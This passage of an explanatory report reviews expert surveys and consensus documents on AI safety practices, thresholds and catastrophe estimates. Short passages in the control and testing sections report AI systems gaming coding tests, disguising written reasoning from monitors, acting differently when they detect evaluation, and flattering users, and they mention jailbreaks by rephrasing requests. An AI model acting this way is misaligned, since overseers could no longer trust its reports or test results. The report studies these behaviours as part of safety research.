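Later surveys of experts have mostly looked at related questions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers thresholds, which are points set in advance beyond which a developer has to take further precautions. It had the same lead researcher as the 2023 survey but a broader group of respondents. Most of the invitations went to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and about a quarter of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the public sector. In September and October 2024, 166 of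 the 379 people invited rated some or all of 98 statements on the −2 to 2 scale.

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (an average of 1.56). They firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments alone set them (−0.42). Acquiescence bias can't explain these negative scores.

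Agreement was weaker on what should happen at a threshold. One of the most divisive questions was whether capability thresholds, which depend on a model's abilities and the safeguards around them, should determine a pause in development, and 21.7% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. This is compatible with the 92% support for pausing in 2023, because people can agree that a company should stop at some point without agreeing on which test result marks that point.

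Respondents also doubted that thresholds would work as intended. They gave an average rating of 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and they generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 versus 1.33). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied they were.

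A study from late 2025 comes closer to showing how much experts expect safety measures to achieve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how likely 24 risks were to cause various levels of harm within five years under two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI, and in the second, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

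Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with new measures, they put all 24 risks above 5% and five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

The scenario describes a general effort rather than specific practices, so the survey doesn't show how much of the improvement the experts would credit to audits or incident reporting. Counting the risks above 10% is also a crude measure, since a fall from 10.5% to 9.5% changes the count as much as a fall from 20% to 6%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the 10% line as a reference point and presents the estimates as a summary of what experts believe.

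### Evidence beyond expert opinion

There is little direct evidence that the practices reduce harm. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025), the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled, but the overall effectiveness of safeguards remained uncertain. Skilled attackers could get around current methods, and developers often applied them inconsistently.

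Evaluators can in principle measure the effect of a technical safeguard by testing the same model with and without it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies and outside evaluators often test only one version. Suppose a released model gives useful answers to 2 out of 100 dangerous questions. If it would answer 60 without safeguards, the safeguards prevent most of the dangerous answers. If it would answer 3, they make almost no difference, and the model is harmless mainly because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Outsiders who see only the released model's result can't tell these cases apart, and a company in the second case may be surprised by how many dangerous questions its next, more knowledgeable model answers.

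Audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are harder to test, because they are meant to prevent rare events at a small number of companies. If twelve developers each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be 0.99^120, or about 30%. If audits halved the risk at every company, it would be 0.995^120, or about 55%. A decade without disasters would be less than twice as likely if audits halved the risk as if they had no effect, so it would be weak evidence that they worked.

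Shorter-term results are more practical to measure. Researchers could count how many serious problems auditors find in models that a company's own staff have already approved, and how many of these the company fixes before release.

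## Do researchers who consider an AI catastrophe unlikely support safety practices?

Many of the specialists who answered the surveys of safety practices were probably already worried about AI. If only worried people favoured audits and incident reporting, the large majorities in these surveys would be little guide to what less worried people think. To check this directly, a researcher could ask the same respondents for their view of each practice and for a catastrophe estimate, the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster (often called p(doom)). The researcher could then compare support among people with low and high estimates.

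No survey appears to have published a comparison of support for specific practices between researchers who consider an AI catastrophe unlikely and those who don't. The specialist surveys led by Schuett and Uuk reported opinions on practices but not catastrophe estimates, while the surveys that collected catastrophe estimates covered safety only in general terms. Indirect evidence suggests that many sceptics support safety research and some of the less demanding practices, but are much less likely to accept pauses, licensing or limits on open models.

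### Experts who call the risks overstated

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked AI experts to rate nine statements about advanced AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements are relevant to this question. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
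|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first two shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% of them agreed with both. That is nearly half (47%) of those who called the risks overstated. The true overlap is probably larger. If the two opinions were unrelated, we would expect about 33% of respondents (0.77 × 0.43) to hold both. But people who think the risks are overstated are presumably less inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about them, so the overlap is most likely between 20% and 33%.

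The third statement supports a stronger conclusion. Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time, while 43% called the risks overstated. At least 26% of respondents, or 60% of those who called the risks overstated, therefore did not agree with the statement, though some of them may have been neutral. The statement also combines two claims, so someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth it has no good way to answer.

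The group averages show the same combination of views. Industry respondents were the most inclined both to call the risks overstated and to reject the idea that safety work wastes time. There were only about 14 of them, judging by the published percentages, so their exact position relative to academics means little. But academics, a much larger group, also leaned towards both views on average.

Field found that opinions on the statements tended to fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think it is similar to other software. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and they want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want more caution about deployment.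 The clusters are only tendencies, and the 20% who must have agreed with both of the first two statements don't fully fit either one.

The people in the tool cluster also knew less about AI safety research. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals such as staying switched on, had a correlation of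 −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Respondents' opinions also barely changed after Field had them read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short, ordinary news article.

The sample limits how far these results generalise. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his own professional contacts, and recruited most of the safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the study. One year of professional experience was enough to qualify. More importantly, agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" commits a respondent to very little, and none of the nine statements mentioned audits, incident reporting or any other safety practice.

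### Catastrophe estimates and safety research in the larger surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveys many more people and asks them both for catastrophe estimates and for how much society should prioritise AI safety research. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which they analysed 1,580. They believe the sample under-represents staff of frontier AI companies, who have been publishing less in the conferences and journal from which AI Impacts drew its list.

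| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 70% | 72% |
| Most optimistic about slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |
| Most optimistic about current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic about faster AI progress | 38% | 34% |

Neither round has a known published breakdown of support for safety research by catastrophe estimate, but the totals again imply a minimum overlap. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from advanced AI, so 62% gave less. Since 70% wanted more priority for safety research, at least 32% of respondents must be in both groups, which is about half of those with estimates below 10%. Among those with estimates below 5%, the minimum is about 29%. In 2024, 49% gave an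 estimate below 10%, and by the same calculation at least 43% of them wanted more priority for safety research.

These figures assume that the respondents who were asked about research priorities resembled the rest, which is reasonable because Grace and colleagues assigned the question at random. The figures are also minimums. The real shares are almost certainly higher, because they would equal these minimums only if everyone with a high estimate wanted more safety research.

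A comparison over time also suggests that support does not depend closely on how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an earlier survey in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% and 48% of respondents wanted more priority for research on minimising AI's risks. In 2023 the median for this kind of outcome was still 5%, but support for more research had risen to 70%. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to a direct question about extinction or disempowerment doubled, while support hardly changed. The doubling overstates the shift in opinion, because many people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few people change their minds. The mean rose by only about two points.

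One reason for the loose connection is that AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. The definition included research on extinction risks, but also work on making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on how to spread the benefits of AI. A researcher who never thinks about extinction could easily want more of the last two. In 2023, half of the respondents to this question saw a version that added reducing bias in AI models as an example, but this made no significant difference to their answers.

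Respondents also worried about other risks. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 70% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI systems with badly specified goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda if they consider those nearly certain.

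### Safety research without a slowdown

Many more researchers want more safety research than want slower progress. AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a slower rate and 72% wanted more priority for safety research, so at least 38% wanted more safety research without preferring slower progress. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to worry that a slowdown would give a less careful competitor the lead.

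More recent figures suggest that opinion on slowing down may have shifted. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. If "more than four in ten" means fewer than half, this group is smaller than the group that wanted a slowdown or a halt, so some supporters of a slowdown or a halt must have given lower estimates, or none.

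The rise from 34% to about 55% is not a reliable measure of change. Cybernews asked about the most powerful models rather than AI progress in general, and it had about a fifteenth as many respondents. It also ran its survey shortly after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, which could have affected people's opinions and who chose to answer. Even so, the even split of 2024 may no longer describe what researchers think.

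Researchers could compare individual answers instead of calculating minimum overlaps, because AI Impacts has published anonymised responses to the 2023 survey (*ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*). About half of the respondents received the question on safety research and nearly all gave a probability for extremely bad outcomes, so roughly 1,300 people should have answered both. Researchers could group them by probability estimate and compare the share in each group that wanted more safety research. This comparison would not cover audits or incident reporting, so a new survey would have to ask about both those practices and the likelihood of catastrophe.

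Such a survey would also need to measure the estimates more carefully, because they are sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked the question. Respondents gave much lower numbers when they first saw examples of other unlikely events. If a respondent might say 5% or 0.1% depending on the form of the question, sorting people into sceptics and worriers by a single answer will misplace many of them. The two groups will look more alike in their opinions of safety practices than they are.

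### What prominent sceptics accept and reject

The writings of well-known sceptics can show which practices they endorse and why, but not how many other researchers agree. The most detailed example is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also think people can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods, such as monitoring, security and limits on what a system may do.

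In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and they do not defend a low estimate themselves. They favour policies that help society withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. These include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, transparency from the developers of high-stakes systems, legal protection for outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. These policies would be useful even if AI never came close to escaping human control. Incident reports, for example, can help a government respond to fraud or faulty medical software.

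They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning the release of open models. They think such rules would be hard to enforce as the cost of building a given level of capability falls. They also expect the rules to leave a few companies in control of a technology that everyone depends on, so that a flaw or security breach at one of them would do far more damage.

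Even where these researchers support testing, they want something different from what many specialists in the 2023 survey wanted. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so most of the defence against fraud has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters. These researchers see red teaming mainly as a source of early warning about what attackers will soon be able to do, and they want third parties rather than developers to lead it. They give less weight to the idea that passing a test makes a model safe to release.

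*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, lists positions that Narayanan and Kapoor share with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass humans within a few years and may then kill them. Both sides agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, that governments should be able to follow what happens inside the AI industry, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions on their own. This is better evidence than a survey majority that people with opposite expectations can support the same practices, because each side knew what the other believed and had to accept the same text. But only a handful of people were involved, and the text does not specify what kind of audit they support.

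Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, is sceptical that AI will cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists his estimate of the probability as below 0.01%. In April 2023, he and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, argued publicly against the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause. LeCun did not object to rules for products sold to the public, but he saw no reason to slow research and development. He has compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which engineers achieved by improving actual engines rather than by solving every problem in advance.

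Ng makes a similar distinction between a technology and its applications. In his newsletter, *The Batch*, he wrote in 2024 that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes sense to regulate these uses but not the motor. He therefore accepts safety rules for AI applications such as medical devices. Both men opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have regulated the largest models themselves.

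This distinction between technology and products is harder to apply to some of the practices on the specialists' lists. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a general-purpose model before anyone knows how customers will use it, so it concerns the technology. Incident reporting can concern a product if the incident involves one. LeCun and Ng's position is therefore compatible with much of ordinary product safety, but compared with Narayanan and Kapoor's, it gives less support to the pre-deployment practices that scored highest in 2023.

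All of these people also had interests that may have influenced their views. LeCun worked for a company that released its models openly, and Ng invests in companies that build on other developers' models. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the same is true for people who work in AI safety and argue for more of it.

### When a low estimate is enough

The standard argument that low estimates are compatible with support for safety practices is that an unlikely disaster can still be worth insuring against. A practice is worthwhile if

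p × L × r + b > c

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, r is the fraction of the risk that the practice removes, b is the practice's ordinary benefit (such as catching faults that annoy customers), and c is its cost.

In this example, L is $100 billion, one of the thresholds for a catastrophic outcome in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares two practices that differ only in cost. Each is assumed to remove 5% of the risk over five years and bring $30 million in ordinary benefits. All figures except the $100 billion are invented.

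| Catastrophe estimate | Total benefit | Incident reporting, costing $20 million | Delaying new models, costing $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $30.5 million | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1% | $80 million | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 20% | $1,030 million | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

All three people support incident reporting. The people at 20% and 1% would support it even if preventing a catastrophe were its only benefit. For the person at 0.01%, preventing a catastrophe is worth only half a million dollars, so that person supports reporting entirely for its ordinary benefits. The delay is worthwhile only for people who put the risk above about 9%. This matches the AI Impacts surveys, where many more people wanted additional safety research than slower progress.

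If the catastrophe is human extinction, the insurance argument may justify too much. A 0.01% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so a practice that removed 5% of that risk would save 40,000 lives on average. On these figures, even someone with LeCun's estimate should accept very expensive precautions. Sceptics can reasonably reply that a number like 0.01% often just means "I don't believe this will happen" and can't support such a calculation. That reply is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using these estimates for policy. The insurance argument is therefore most persuasive for moderate losses, where the probabilities are easier to defend.

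The argument also weakens when a practice creates risks of its own. Suppose a licensing system removes 5% of the risk of an AI catastrophe but adds half a percentage point to the chance of an equally bad outcome, because it concentrates power in a few companies and the agency that licenses them. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, licensing removes one percentage point of risk and adds half a point, so it is worth having. For someone who puts it at 1%, licensing removes only 0.05 points and still adds half a point, so it does more harm than good. A lower estimate would make incident reporting less valuable, but not harmful. Compromise over licensing is difficult because making the system cheaper would not address the sceptic's objection.

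Concern about concentration of power extends beyond sceptics, since it was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* even with new safety measures. Someone worried about AI could therefore also oppose licensing if they thought it would do more to concentrate power than to prevent accidents or misuse.

Disagreement over the more expensive practices might shrink if estimates of the risk were closer together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spend weeks discussing why they disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate stayed near 0.1% and the worried group's near 20%. The project did not poll participants on safety practices, but it looked for events that would change their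 minds. The most informative was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would have closed only a small part of the gap, but it means both groups have a reason to want outsiders to run dangerous-capability evaluations and publish the results.

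## What have scientists agreed in joint statements?

A joint statement shows who signed but not who declined, and its drafters may have changed the text several times to win over people who objected to earlier versions.

Negotiation can set a much higher bar than a survey majority. Suppose that 100 people are working on a text and that any of them can block a sentence. If each person has a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the sentence survives with a probability of

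0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

or 13%. Most statements as popular as the top ones in the 2023 survey of practices, with 98% agreement, would therefore fail. Drafters can rescue such a sentence by weakening it, for example by changing "developers should commission outside audits" to "outside audits are an important subject for research". If everyone accepts the new wording, we learn that all 100 people can live with it. We don't learn that 98 of them wanted something stronger.

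Many drafting groups don't give every participant a veto. The organisers then decide when a text is close enough to participants' views, and readers can't tell how many objections the organisers overruled.

The number of signatures on a joint statement shows the minimum number of people willing to endorse it publicly. If 300 AI researchers sign, that is enough to refute a claim that no serious researcher holds the view. The count gives little indication of the proportion who agree, because 300 signatories could be 75% of 400 people who considered signing or 3% of 10,000. Who signed can be more informative than how many did, particularly if the signatories come from rival companies or countries and had reasons not to agree.

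### How the Singapore Consensus was made

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, tried to identify the technical research that AI safety most needs. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the document at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

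A planning committee of eight scientists prepared the first draft. They started from the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence published in January 2025, and added proposals from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. All participants received the draft, and the organisers revised it in response to several rounds of written and spoken comments. Participants could suggest new topics, but the starting list came from work already prominent in the field.

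Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated this document around a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 and dated the second edition July 2026. More than 100 people again took part, this time from 13 countries. The steering committee grew to 14 and kept all eight members of the 2025 committee, but most of the other contributors were new. They included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the Chinese contributors in 2025 had come from universities, research institutes and a non-profit organisation.

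People from competing American and Chinese companies worked on the same list, but they did not commit their employers to anything. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals. The organisers describe the process without mentioning any votes or any rule for deciding when a point had "broad consensus". Being named as a contributor therefore shows that someone took part, but is weaker evidence that they accept any particular sentence.

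Agreement was easier because both editions cover technical research and exclude research on policy. Song and colleagues also highlight "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by cooperating. They compare these to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information even though they compete for customers. For example, an AI company that finds that a new system could help criminals may want others to know so they can take precautions. It may be less willing to share the methods that drew out the dangerous ability, since others could use them to do harm.

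This distinction may help explain why specialists in the 2023 survey strongly supported incident reporting but were lukewarm about labs notifying each other before a launch. Information about a hazard helps everyone, while advance notice of a launch mostly helps competitors.

Researchers use terms such as "alignment" in several incompatible senses, so the 2025 contributors included a glossary. They wrote its definitions only for their own document and did not claim that they were better than others.

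### The research areas

Both editions group the research by the point at which it would reduce harm. The 2025 edition has three areas (risk assessment, development and control), and the 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience.

**Risk assessment** means estimating how likely and how severe a harm could be. One method is the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with the help of an AI system and others attempt it without. The difference in their performance is an estimate of how much the system would help an attacker. This is more informative than checking whether a model can answer dangerous questions, because attackers may already be able to find the answers easily or may be held back by something else.

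Outside evaluators also need a way to test models safely. Contributors to both editions describe a double-blind arrangement as the ideal. Evaluators would have no direct access to the model's weights, so they couldn't leak or steal them, and the developer couldn't see exactly which tests they ran, so it couldn't prepare the model for those tests. The contributors consider such infrastructure feasible but don't yet know how much access each kind of evaluation requires. Respondents to the 2023 survey could agree to "third-party audits" without taking a position on this.

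**Development** covers the methods for building a system that behaves as intended. For example, a developer could remove texts about biological weapons from the data before training a model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite an experiment that compared this kind of filtering with methods applied after the main training. Filtering made the model more than ten times as resistant to someone later teaching it the missing knowledge. This resistance is particularly useful for models with published weights, since anyone can retrain them. It is still unclear which abilities developers can remove this way, and filtering experiments are expensive because they require training models from scratch.

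**Control** means monitoring a finished system and intervening when something goes wrong. Many systems write out their reasoning before acting, and a monitor can check this text for signs of trouble. In one case, an AI system wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. A monitor can become less reliable if developers also use its verdicts for training, and researchers are looking for ways to keep systems from disguising their written reasoning.

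**Societal resilience** means limiting the damage when the other measures fail. DNA manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software companies can get better at fixing the flaws that AI systems find. The contributors also include shared incident reporting in this category, which they describe as an area of mutual interest for companies and countries.

The list overlaps with the practices specialists supported most in the surveys, but being on it does not mean that a method works. In both editions, the contributors write that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A model might also behave worse than it did in any test. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch that an update had made GPT-4o so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour. Dangerous-capability evaluations can therefore give good evidence that a model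 is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

The same applies to removing specific knowledge through unlearning, one of the least popular measures in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues. The 2026 contributors list better unlearning methods as a priority but report that the best current ones withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining by an attacker. The survey result is compatible with that priority, since a method can be a research priority because it doesn't work well yet.

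### What changed between the editions

The most visible change is that societal resilience, a short part of the chapter on control in 2025, became more prominent in 2026. The 2026 contributors justify this by arguing that the growing number of incidents shows prevention alone is not enough.

They also added sections on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, and on models with published weights, which they estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs for its task) and interruptibility (being able to stop it). The principles resemble the practices in the specialist surveys more closely than most of the main report does. The contributors note that the evidence behind the principles varies considerably.

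Testing had become harder in the meantime, because some models now recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The 2026 contributors therefore give more weight to evaluations that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

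The contributors became less confident in some methods. In 2025 they wrote that mechanistic interpretability offered a unique way to assess a model's internal workings. By 2026 they considered it unclear how much practical value it added over simpler methods. A shorter discussion replaced the section on designing systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and it describes these methods as currently impractical for frontier systems. These revisions count in the document's favour because they show that the contributors did more than list the research topics each of them preferred.

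Song and colleagues stated that experts disagreed on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems, with some finding it implausible and others likely. The equivalent section of the 2026 edition leaves this out. Its contributors still hold that current systems cannot cause a full loss of control, but they add that scientists have "credible fears" of AI systems soon spreading online like an invasive species. Researchers had not necessarily come to agree in the meantime, since the two editions had largely different contributors and researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe still varied widely in the most recent surveys.

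The 2026 contributors also moved closer to policy, though they insist they did not write a policy document. In 2025 they had noted that technical solutions were not sufficient for safety. In 2026 they called for stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt good practices, and asked policymakers to set reporting requirements that would give researchers better evidence. They argue that researchers had known for years how to mitigate the kinds of problems behind some prominent incidents of the past year, and that market incentives alone had not prevented them. On child sexual abuse material, for example, they consider the science comparatively mature and see a lack of adoption and common standards as the main obstacle.

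The document is therefore relevant to more than research funding. If companies don't use existing methods, further agreement about which methods are good will not by itself solve the problem.

### Putting the research areas in order

The 2026 contributors report a high level of agreement on which priorities to list, but acknowledge that they don't all rank them the same way. The list is therefore of limited use to a funder who can afford only a few of the priorities. A survey can show disagreement about ranking, which a joint text tends to obscure.

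*Expert Survey* (2025) tried to rank 105 areas of technical research. The researchers invited 515 people, most of whom had written important papers in these areas, and 53 of them rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents first chose the broad fields they knew and then rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

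The researchers ranked the areas by multiplying each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating, so the maximum score was 25. Respondents did not have to compare areas with one another. The table shows the top five and bottom five of the 76 areas that received enough ratings.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
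| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Applying control theory to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 10–11 |
| Preventing attackers from reconstructing a model through queries | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 | 3–4 |
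| Theory of why oversized networks generalise | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| The geometry of training errors | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

A single rating can change an area's exact position. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average would have been 4.33 and its score 4.33 × 4.25 ≈ 18.4, putting it sixth. One person's opinion is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the top and bottom of the table, although the same three or four people may have supplied the ratings for several rows.

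The list of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains a slip. The researchers say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. The published list is the top 15 by score. Applying the stated rule would also give 15 areas, but communication between AI agents and the alignment of AI with diverse values would replace those two.

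More seriously, people rated fields they had chosen and often worked in, and specialists who have spent years on a problem usually think that it matters and that money would help. This weakens the finding that all but one of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable, which the researchers treat as a strong signal for funders. The finding would be more persuasive if respondents had also rated areas outside their own fields.

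The ranking also depends on the $10 million budget. Research on controlling access to a model's weights scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. The researchers suggest that problems like this need larger and longer programmes, so the low rank is not a reason for a government with a billion dollars to spend to ignore the area.

Despite these weaknesses, the survey supports the Singapore Consensus on a central point, the need for better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Six of the survey's ten highest-ranked areas concern such evaluations. They are also prominent in both editions of the Consensus, and the 2026 contributors think improving them may be critical within months. Both sources also emphasise monitoring agents and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The two sources are only partly independent, because both groups drew on some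 of the same earlier overviews when they compiled their lists.

The survey is most useful where it reveals disagreement about something that a consensus document includes. Twelve people rated the importance and tractability of building AI systems whose properties engineers can verify. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation was about 1.6 for importance and 1.7 for tractability. It would have been about 2 if half had answered 1 and half had answered 5, so opinion was close to as divided as it could be. The 2025 edition of the Consensus gave related methods their own section, but a reader would not have learned from it that specialists disagreed so sharply about them.

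The survey has no findings on audits, because the researchers excluded 29 areas that too few people had rated. These included "auditing mechanisms" and all the areas under fairness, ethics and privacy. The exclusions reflect who responded and don't imply that the areas are unimportant.

### A report that makes no recommendations

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dealt with disagreement differently, by trying to say where the evidence was inconclusive. They aimed to summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities, its risks and ways of managing those risks. More than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

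The participants held a wide range of opinions. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a "normal technology", belonged to the writing group, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could escape human control, were also senior advisers. This range makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp. But the report isn't evidence of what any of these people believe, because a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it.

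The writers describe the evidence on safeguards as mixed. Models have become harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The writers therefore favour combining several imperfect safeguards, because one may catch what another misses.

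Suppose a company uses three safeguards that each stop 80% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks get through. If the attacks that beat one also beat the other two, 20% get through, the same as with a single safeguard. The number of safeguards a company uses is therefore a poor measure of how safe its models are.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters and opponents of a new law could both quote this passage accurately. The report does not recommend specific policies, and the advisory panel endorsed no regulatory approach. It would be wrong to claim that more than 100 experts called for mandatory audits in the report, or that they advised against them.

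This restraint probably helped bring so many governments and companies into the process. But it also means that readers learn what the evidence is without learning what the people who know it best would do.

### Does agreement shrink as demands grow?

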